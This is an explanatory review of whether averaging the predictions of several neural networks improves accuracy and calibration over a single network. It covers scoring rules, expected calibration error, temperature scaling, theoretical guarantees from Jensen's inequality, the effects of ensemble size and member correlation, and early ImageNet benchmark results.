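# Do Ensembles of Neural Network Weights Improve Accuracy and Calibration over a Single Network?

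## What is compared and how it is scored

A neural network for classification takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of K possible classes. The probabilities depend on the network's weights. Large networks have millions or billions of these adjustable numbers. Training searches for one setting of the weights that gives high probability to the correct classes in a set of labelled examples. The weights are then fixed, so the same input always produces the same probabilities. A single network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

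A weight ensemble uses several settings of the weights. It runs the input through the network once with each setting and averages the predictions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Here x is the input, y is a class, w_m is one setting of the weights, called a member, and M is the number of members. People build ensembles in the hope that the averaged prediction will be correct more often and that its confidence will more closely match how often it is correct. This match is called calibration. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when confidence is low.

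Ensembles have a strong reputation for both accuracy and calibration. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe ensembles of separately trained networks as the de facto gold standard. They also report cautions from the literature that much of the benefit may be available with fewer computing resources, and that common scores overstate the gain unless researchers control for calibration. The result therefore depends a good deal on how researchers produce the ensemble's members, what they compare it with and which score they use.

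### Where the members come from

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, treat each method as a probability distribution over weights and the ensemble members as draws from it.

The most direct method is to train the network M times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. This gives a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its distribution gives equal probability to each of the M trained sets of weights. The ensemble needs M times the storage of a single network and M times the computation for training and prediction, and M is often five.

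Snapshot ensembles take their members from one training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rises and falls in cycles, and the program saves a copy of the weights once per cycle.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, and each pass through the network counts as one member of the ensemble.

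The remaining methods come from Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the training data D. The ideal prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

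Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, but a weight ensemble approximates it when the members are drawn from the posterior or a similar distribution.

- **Variational inference** chooses a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. Every weight then needs a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of parameters.
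- **The Laplace approximation** starts from an ordinary trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights, wide in directions where the training loss is flat and narrow where it curves steeply. Practitioners often apply it to the last layer only, and it needs no retraining.
- **SWAG**, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, fits a Gaussian to the weights that the final phase of training passes through. New members are then draws from that Gaussian.
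- **Markov chain sampling** takes a random walk through the space of weights that, in the long run, visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a faithful and very expensive version; Langevin sampling is cheaper and adds noise to ordinary training steps.

Here, "stochastic sampling methods" are methods that draw many weight settings from one training run or one fitted distribution, such as Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and Langevin sampling. They mainly reduce the amount of training needed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) report that, for k members, a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference all need k passes per prediction, but the deep ensemble stores k networks, dropout stores one, and variational inference stores the equivalent of two.

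### Averaging probabilities, logits or weights

The formula above averages probabilities, and "ensemble" without further qualification means that. There are two other things one could average, and they behave differently.

Before a network returns probabilities it computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

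$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

An ensemble can average its members' logits and then apply the softmax. As *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out, adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so one very confident member has more influence than it would if the probabilities were averaged. For example, suppose three members choosing between two classes give the first class probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging the probabilities gives the first class 0.46, so the ensemble picks the second class. Averaging the logits gives the first class 0.65 after the softmax, so the ensemble picks the first.

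*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared ways of averaging members' outputs on CREMA-D, a collection of audio-visual clips of actors expressing emotions, using ensembles of two to eight members. At every size, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy and averaging uncorrected probabilities gave the lowest. Averaging probabilities after correcting the confidence of each type of member gave accuracy in between. These results may not carry over to ensembles of several copies of one network, because the ensembles tested mix audio and video models, whose confidences need not be on the same scale.

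Averaging the members' weights, rather than their predictions, produces a single network that takes no more computation to run than one member. Its predictions are not the average of the members' predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from the later part of a training run, is therefore a way of training a single network, and Ashukha and colleagues class it with the training techniques. Weight averaging also depends on the weights being near one another. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, separately trained networks end up in different low-loss regions with high-loss barriers between them. There is no particular reason to expect a network halfway between two such regions to work.

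### The test images

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each has 50,000 training images, of which researchers often set aside 5,000 for tuning, and 10,000 test images. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation and testing. Ordinary test data are test images from the same source as the training images.

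Real inputs are often worse than that. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation images with 15 algorithms in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
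| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five intensities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. There are also four extra corruption types, one per group. The same procedure produced CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions, because the purpose is to measure how well they handle unfamiliar damage. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types at five intensities, for 80 combinations, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

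Corrupted pictures are one case of shifted inputs, where the distribution of inputs has changed but the correct answer is still one of the K classes. If a network classifies only animals and vehicles, however, none of its classes is correct for a picture of a house number. Accuracy and calibration have no meaning for such inputs, so researchers look only at whether the network's confidence drops.

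### Accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the predicted class is the correct one:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

where n is the number of test inputs, ŷ_i the predicted class, y_i the correct one, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if not. It ignores confidence entirely. A network that is right with probability 0.51 scores the same as one that is right with probability 0.99.

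The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood is better. A prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, one that gives it 0.01 scores 4.6, and the score has no upper limit. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the overall score, which Ovadia and colleagues list as the measure's main drawback.

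The Brier score takes the squared distance between all K probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k\mid x_i)-\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]\bigr)^2$$

Lower scores are again better, and the maximum is 2. Some papers also divide by K, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Ovadia and colleagues include the division in their printed formula, but their ImageNet scores are mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. With 1,000 classes, the divided score cannot exceed 0.002, so their tables must use the undivided form.

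Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For the Brier score with two classes a line of algebra is enough. If the true probability of the first class is q and the stated one is p, the expected score is

$$2\bigl[q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\bigr]=2(p-q)^2+2q(1-q)$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the outcome, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term before it is zero only when p equals q. Both scores are also convex, so averaged probabilities cannot score worse than the members do on average. But each score combines calibration with the ability to tell the classes apart, so we cannot tell from a better score alone which of the two has improved.

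### Expected calibration error

To isolate calibration, most papers report the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into S bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

B_s is the set of predictions in bin s, and |B_s| is the number of predictions in it. For example, a network might make 50 predictions with confidence 0.95 and 50 with confidence 0.65. If 45 of the first group are correct, the accuracy is 0.90 and the network is overconfident by 0.05. If 35 of the second group are correct, the accuracy is 0.70 and the network is underconfident by 0.05. Each group contains half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. The absolute value keeps the two errors from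 cancelling, but it also means the ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

If all 100 predictions instead go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.80, 80 of the 100 are correct, and the ECE is zero. Two bins of equal width give the same ECE, because both groups lie above 0.5. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of binning, which can conceal opposite errors inside a bin.

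A forecaster can exploit this without manipulating the bins. The table shows the scores for the same 100 two-class predictions with confidence stated in three different ways.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.481 | 0.305 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 (true rates) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.300 |
| 0.80 for every prediction | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |

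Stating 0.80 for every prediction discards information about which predictions are safer. It yields a perfect ECE of zero but the worst NLL and Brier score. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, and Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, both describe the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, such a classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1 and is right one time in ten. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is a poor 0.90. The ECE is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a low value is useful only when accuracy is also good.

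The measured ECE can depend heavily on the number of bins. Gopalan and Hu show this with a two-class version of the ECE, which compares the predicted probability of one class with how often that class occurs. In their example, two inputs are equally common, and one is always class 0 while the other is always class 1. A predictor that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 for both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities change to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, the exact ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, because each prediction now identifies its input and is far from that input's actual class. The binned ECE stays at 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, but rises to 0.499 with an even number, because a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them.

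Trained networks rarely behave this badly, but estimates of their ECE are still unreliable. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that the ECE is a biased estimate whose error depends strongly on the number of bins. Using a smoother method instead of bins does not solve the problem, because according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the closely related squared version can be consistent without assumptions about the data. A more serious problem for comparing ensembles with single networks is that the bias may differ between models, as Ashukha and colleagues point out, so a small difference in ECE need not reflect a difference in calibration. The ECE also considers only the top class and ignores the other K − 1 probabilities. Large differences in ECE are still informative, but rankings that depend on the third decimal place probably are not.

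### Temperature scaling and fair comparison

A good deal of miscalibration has a cheap remedy. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_T(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. To find T, one minimises the NLL on held-out labelled data, which takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

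Guo and colleagues popularized ECE for neural networks. They found that the networks of 2017 were badly overconfident, and that dividing the logits by a single fitted number corrected most of the overconfidence. This reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.3% to 2.0% for a 161-layer network on ImageNet. They attribute the overconfidence partly to training on NLL, which a network can lower only by becoming more confident once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse. Gillis and Trappenberg report that later architectures are often better calibrated without correction, so these figures describe networks from around 2017.

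In the example of the 100 predictions, the network is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. A single temperature cannot correct both groups because it moves both confidences in the same direction. The best temperature, about 1.23, lowers them to 0.92 and 0.62. This reduces the NLL from 0.481 to 0.475, but the ECE only falls from 0.050 to 0.047, and the underconfident group becomes more underconfident.

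Temperature scaling also works on an ensemble. Averaged probabilities have no logits of their own, but Mattei and Loureiro show that their logarithms work equally well. This means raising each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Scaling the members before averaging is a different operation and can change the predicted class, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes.

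An overconfident network may have a worse NLL than an ensemble of five partly because of its temperature alone. Adjusting the temperature would close that part of the gap without training four more networks. Ashukha and colleagues therefore propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood (NLL with the sign reversed) computed at the best temperature for each single network or ensemble. Ensembles need the correction too, because their default temperature tends to be better than a single network's but still not the best. To avoid fitting and scoring on the same images, they split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on one half, score on the other, then swap the halves, and average the results over five such splits.

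Temperature scaling can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues added test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of each image, to a deep ensemble. The augmentation worsened the log-likelihood measured before temperature scaling but improved the log-likelihood measured after it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats overall confidence as a confounder that can hide trends between models, and uses temperature scaling to remove it.

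The calibrated log-likelihood still depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 across the models that Ashukha and colleagues tested, so a better value will often reflect only higher accuracy. The temperature is fitted on held-out images, and if those are clean but the inputs in use are blurred or noisy, the fitted value may no longer be suitable. A fair comparison on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of how the models compare on shifted inputs.

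## What averaging guarantees in theory

The NLL and the Brier score are both convex functions of the predicted probabilities. The graph of a convex function never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. This is Jensen's inequality. For a convex score L and M members that predict p₁, …, p_M for the same input, it gives

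$$L\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Bigr)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L(p_m)$$

The left side is the ensemble's score and the right side is the members' average score. For the NLL, with y as the correct class, the inequality becomes

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y)\Bigr)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_m(y)$$

This is the familiar fact that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean.

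*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies the inequality to both scores. The inequality holds for each input, whichever class is correct, so it also holds on average over any test set, clean or corrupted. It holds for any members, whether they are separately trained networks, dropout passes or draws from a posterior.

### The gain in Brier score is the members' variance

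For the Brier score the size of the gain has an exact formula. Take one class k, let y_k be 1 if that class is correct and 0 if not, and let p̄_k be the ensemble's probability for it. Each member's error p_{m,k} − y_k is the sum of its distance from the ensemble, p_{m,k} − p̄_k, and the ensemble's own error, p̄_k − y_k. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{m,k}-y_k)^2=(\bar p_k-y_k)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2$$

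The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The mean member score minus the ensemble score therefore equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies this identity to forecasts of yes-or-no questions, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). Abe and colleagues give the correct sign in their appendix, but the body of their paper reverses the difference to ensemble minus members, which is never positive and so cannot equal a variance.

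Suppose there are two classes, and three ensemble members give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. For simplicity, this example uses a one-sided Brier score, which counts only the correct class. The full two-class score is twice as large.

| | Probability of correct class | NLL | One-sided Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| Member B | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.16 |
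| Member C | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.49 |
| Mean of the three scores | | 0.607 | 0.22 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.16 |

The gap in Brier score is 0.06, and the variance of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 is also 0.06.

Member A is much better than the ensemble here, and member B is equally good. Averaging guarantees only that the ensemble's NLL is no higher than the mean NLL of its members. Over a whole test set, the ensemble can still beat every member if different members do well on different inputs. Suppose A, B and C give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one image, and these values rotate among them over two more images. Each member then has a mean NLL of 0.607, while the ensemble has an NLL of 0.511 on every image.

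The average member is often the right baseline, because networks that differ only in their random starting weights have the same expected score, and nobody knows before testing which will turn out best. The ensemble's expected score is then at least as good as that of one network from the same training procedure, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) point out in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* This guarantee does not cover a different single network, such as a larger one that needs as much computation as the whole ensemble.

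The identity also shows that a large gain is not in itself a good sign. Three members that all give 0.6 have the same average as members that give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so both ensembles score 0.16. The gain is zero when all three give 0.6, and it is larger in the table only because the average member is worse. Wood and colleagues proved in 2023 that an ensemble's NLL can be decomposed exactly into bias, variance and diversity. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that more diversity lowers the loss if bias and variance stay fixed, but a change in training that makes members disagree more will often change those too.

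The variance does not depend on the correct answer, so one can measure the Brier gain on unlabelled inputs, and the gain is the same whether the ensemble is right or wrong. The gain also grows on shifted inputs whenever the members disagree more there. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of deep ensembles for forecasting El Niño, predicts the same for any convex score and finds that the NLL gain grew with the members' variance under shift. But these gains are relative to the ensemble's own members, whose scores may be getting worse at the same time.

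### Logits, temperature and calibration

Averaging logits guarantees that the ensemble's NLL is no higher than the members' mean NLL, but there is no such guarantee for the Brier score. After the softmax, each class's probability is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, divided by the sum Z of those geometric means over all classes. The ensemble's NLL is therefore the members' mean NLL plus log Z. Z is at most 1, because geometric means never exceed arithmetic means and the arithmetic means add up to 1. The NLL gain, −log Z, is the same whichever class is correct, as is the Brier gain from averaging probabilities. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) prefer averaging logits for measuring disagreement, partly because the NLL gain doesn't depend on the correct class.

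Averaging logits carries no such guarantee for the Brier score. Suppose two members give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it one in a million. Averaging their logits gives the correct class about 0.04, for a one-sided Brier score of 0.92, while the members' mean score is 0.34. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct class 0.6, for a score of 0.16.

The guarantee still holds if one temperature-scales the members before averaging them. The scaled members are still M predictions, so the NLL of their average is at most their mean NLL. The gain from averaging may shrink considerably once each member has its best temperature, but it cannot become negative. Jensen's inequality does not give the same guarantee if one scales the ensemble only after averaging.

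The guarantee also does not cover the ECE, which is not an average of convex scores over inputs. Averaging tends to lower confidence, so its effect on calibration depends on whether the members were overconfident.

### How much each further member adds

To see the effect of M, fix one input and suppose that the members are independent draws from the same distribution, as separately trained networks are once the training data are fixed. Let μ be the prediction averaged over all possible members, and let σ² be the variance of a member's prediction around μ, summed over classes. The variance of an average of M independent draws is σ²/M, so the expected Brier score of the ensemble is

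$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}_M]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-y_k)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

The first term is the error the members share, and adding members does not reduce it. The second term is σ² for a single network and falls towards zero as M grows. The largest possible gain is therefore σ², and M members achieve 1 − 1/M of it. Two members achieve half, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%, so doubling an ensemble from five to ten increases the gain by only an eighth.

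The same calculation explains a correction that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use. The variance within an ensemble of M networks is on average only (1 − 1/M)σ², so they multiply the measured disagreement by M/(M − 1), which doubles it when M = 2, to estimate what an infinitely large ensemble would gain. Someone who has trained two networks can therefore estimate roughly how much adding eight more would help, but the estimate is only useful over many test inputs.

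For the NLL the 1/M law is an approximation. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}_M]\approx-\log\mu_y+\frac{\sigma_y^2}{2M\mu_y^2}$$

where σ_y² is the variance of the probability that members give to the correct class. The approximation is good when this probability varies little compared with its mean, and poor when some members give the correct class almost nothing. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, collect two tests on real networks. Both fit the curve E + F/M^b to the NLL, where E is the loss of an unlimited ensemble. The exponent b was about 0.8 in image experiments by Lobacheva and colleagues (2020), and just over 1 in experiments on language models with limited training text. With b = 0.8, five members capture 72% of the possible gain and ten capture 84%, so the simple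 law is a little optimistic there but not far off. Lobacheva and colleagues also found that a curve fitted on up to four members predicted the loss of 64 accurately.

Mattei and Garreau proved a more general result for any convex score. If the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint distribution, the expected score never gets worse when the ensemble grows from M − 1 members to M. To prove this, they leave out each member in turn, which produces M smaller ensembles of M − 1 members. The full ensemble's prediction is the average of the smaller ensembles' predictions, so by Jensen's inequality its score is at most the average of their scores. Exchangeability means that the smaller ensembles all have the same expected score, so the full ensemble's expected score is at most that score.

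Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout satisfy the exchangeability condition. Methods in which each member depends on the earlier ones, such as boosting, do not, and snapshot ensembles probably do not either, because each saved copy continues the training of the previous one. Without exchangeability, adding a member can make the ensemble worse even if all members are equally good. In Mattei and Garreau's counterexample, the third member is a copy of the first, so the average puts weight 2/3 on one prediction and 1/3 on the other, and its variance rises from σ²/2 to 5σ²/9. Even with exchangeable members, the result holds only in expectation, so a particular sixth network can still harm a particular ensemble of five.

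### Correlated members

Members that come from one training run tend to make the same errors. Suppose that each member's prediction has variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Bigr)$$

Gillis and Trappenberg give the equivalent form for regression, in which the variance is divided by M and the covariance between pairs of members is multiplied by 1 − 1/M. The expected Brier gain over one member is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M). Five members still achieve 80% of the maximum gain, but that maximum falls as the correlation ρ between members rises. The table gives the gain as a share of σ².

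| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the correlation between members is 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of them reduces variance no more than averaging two independent ones. At 0.8, it reduces variance less than averaging two independent ones. This is the theoretical case for training networks separately, even when another method can produce hundreds of members with little extra computation. It depends on the members being equally good and equally variable under both methods, which experiments have to test.

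### Why accuracy can fall

The error rate is not a convex function of the probabilities, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it. If three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 to the correct one of two classes, two of them are right, but their average is 0.373, so the ensemble is wrong. Its NLL is still better than the members' mean (0.99 against 1.22), as the inequality guarantees. An ensemble can also be right when most of its members are wrong, for example when they assign 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90 to the correct class.

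Most theory about accuracy concerns majority votes, where each member names one class. This is the same as averaging after each member puts all its probability on its top class, so the results apply to averaged probabilities only where the two methods usually agree. The classical result is Condorcet's from 1785. If three voters each err independently with probability q, the majority errs with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is 0.216 for q = 0.3. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that the members must beat chance and their errors must be unrelated.

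Under idealised conditions, an ensemble needs only three members to achieve an optimal error bound. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, assume noiseless labels that some classifier in a known class fits perfectly. They split n training examples into three equal parts and train one classifier to fit each part without error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the majority vote has an error of at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, where d measures how flexible the class is. No learning method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, and some single classifiers that fit all the data do worse. The vote errs only where at least two of the three classifiers err, and the proof shows that these overlaps are small. But the constant in the proof is ten million, so the bound is above 100% for any training set with fewer than ten million examples. The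 members of a deep ensemble also share all their training data, so nothing ensures that the overlaps are small.

When members' errors overlap, a vote can have up to twice the average error of its members. Twice is the limit because the vote is wrong only where at least half of the members are wrong. For example, if 50 of 101 members are always right and the other 51 all fail on the same 10% of inputs, the average error is about 5% and the vote's error is 10%.

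Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, rule out such cases with a condition that they call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a given input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

$$P\bigl(W\in[t,\tfrac12)\bigr)\ge P\bigl(W\in[\tfrac12,1-t]\bigr)$$

For example, inputs on which 30% to 50% of the members are wrong must be at least as common as those on which 50% to 70% are wrong. Theisen and colleagues proved that a competent ensemble's vote is never less accurate than its average member. They also bounded the size of the improvement. Let R be the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree, divided by the average error rate, and let I be the share of the average error that voting removes. For K classes,

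$$R\ge I\ge\frac{2(K-1)}{K}R-\frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The upper limit exists because a vote can correct a member only on inputs where it disagrees with that member. With two classes, the lower limit is R − 1, so if members err on 10% of inputs and disagree on 13%, voting removes at least 30% of the errors. With ten classes, the lower limit is positive only when R exceeds 1.44. Both limits therefore depend on disagreement relative to error, not on disagreement alone.

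In Theisen and colleagues' experiments, the competence condition held almost everywhere, including on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but failed slightly on two of seven language tasks. The improvement rose almost linearly with R, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. When networks had fitted all their training examples correctly, R was often below 1 and voting helped less. This happened with many ensembles of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and with all ensembles of 25 copies of the 2018 language model BERT trained on small tasks. Ensembles of 100 draws from a Bayesian posterior had R above 1 and gained more. They attribute the difference to how closely the members fit the training data. That is plausible, but the Bayesian ensembles also differed from the others in architecture and had many more members, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

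### Accuracy as the ensemble grows

Accuracy need not improve steadily with M even when the NLL does, because a test set mixes inputs on which adding members eventually helps with inputs on which it eventually hurts. Mattei and Garreau studied ensembles of independent members and compared each with μ, the prediction an ensemble approaches as M grows. On an input where μ favours the correct class, the expected error eventually falls with M, under some regularity conditions. Where μ gives the correct class the lowest probability, the expected error eventually rises. A single network is sometimes right on such an input by luck, and averaging many networks makes this less likely.

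They illustrated this with a small dropout network that distinguishes melanomas from benign growths, trained on 1,548 images and tested on 443. Over 500 repetitions, average NLL fell steadily as the ensemble grew, while accuracy followed no clear pattern. Accuracy rose on the test images that the limiting prediction classified correctly and fell on the rest.

Majority votes can also end in ties, a problem Condorcet noticed. If voters err independently with probability 0.3 and a tie counts as an error, the error rate is 0.30 for one voter, 0.51 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.35 for four. Averaged probabilities almost never tie exactly, so this reason to prefer an odd number of networks applies only to voting.

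For larger ensembles, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, estimate the vote's error from three trained members. With two classes their estimate is

$$\text{vote error}\approx\frac43\Bigl(\text{average error}-\frac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement}\Bigr)$$

and with more classes there is a correction for members that are wrong in different ways. Disagreement here includes pairing a member with itself, so it grows as 1 − 1/M, just like the Brier gain. If each member errs on 5% of inputs and two different members disagree on 6%, the estimate is 4.0% for three members, 3.5% for five and 2.7% in the limit. The factor 4/3 rests on a conjecture about networks that fit their training data perfectly, to which Kim and colleagues found one exception. The formula also fails for a single member, where it gives 6.7% instead of 5%. For several members, however, the estimates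 were close to the measured errors on five image collections.

Correlation limits accuracy as well. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model a two-class task in which every member has accuracy α. A member is wrong when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold. The score combines the difficulty of the input, which all members share, with noise of the member's own, and any two members' scores have correlation ρ. In an unlimited ensemble the individual noise averages out, and the majority is wrong exactly when the shared part alone is below the threshold. This happens with probability

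$$\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\Bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For members with 80% accuracy, the error falls from 20% to a limit of 4.6% if ρ is 0.25, 11.7% if it is 0.5 and 17.3% if it is 0.8. Turkmen and colleagues had ensembles of different language models in mind. Copies of one network that share their architecture and training data have even more reason to find the same inputs difficult.

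## Benchmarks on ordinary test data

In expectation, averaging the predictions of separately trained networks can't worsen the NLL or the Brier score, but we can't tell from theory how large the gain is for a real network. Researchers have measured it since 2016, mostly on image classifiers.

### The paper that made deep ensembles standard

In 2016, research on uncertainty in neural networks was mostly Bayesian, and its methods were hard to implement and slow to train. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed a simpler procedure in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016, published 2017). They train each network on a proper scoring rule, which for a classifier can be the usual NLL. They optionally add adversarial training, which copies each training example and shifts every input value in the copy by 1% of its range in the direction that increases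 the loss. The network then trains on both versions. They train M networks this way, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of the data, and average their probabilities. They recommend M = 5 by default.

Every network in the ensemble trains on the whole training set. Bagging, an older technique, trains each network on its own random resample of the data so that the networks differ more. But a resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse.

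"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With the same number of passes per prediction, the ensembles had lower error, NLL and Brier score on both. Adversarial training helped at every ensemble size on MNIST. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

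On ImageNet, they had only enough computing power to test the effect of ensemble size, using the Inception image network. The Brier scores below are in the undivided form.

| Networks | Error | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

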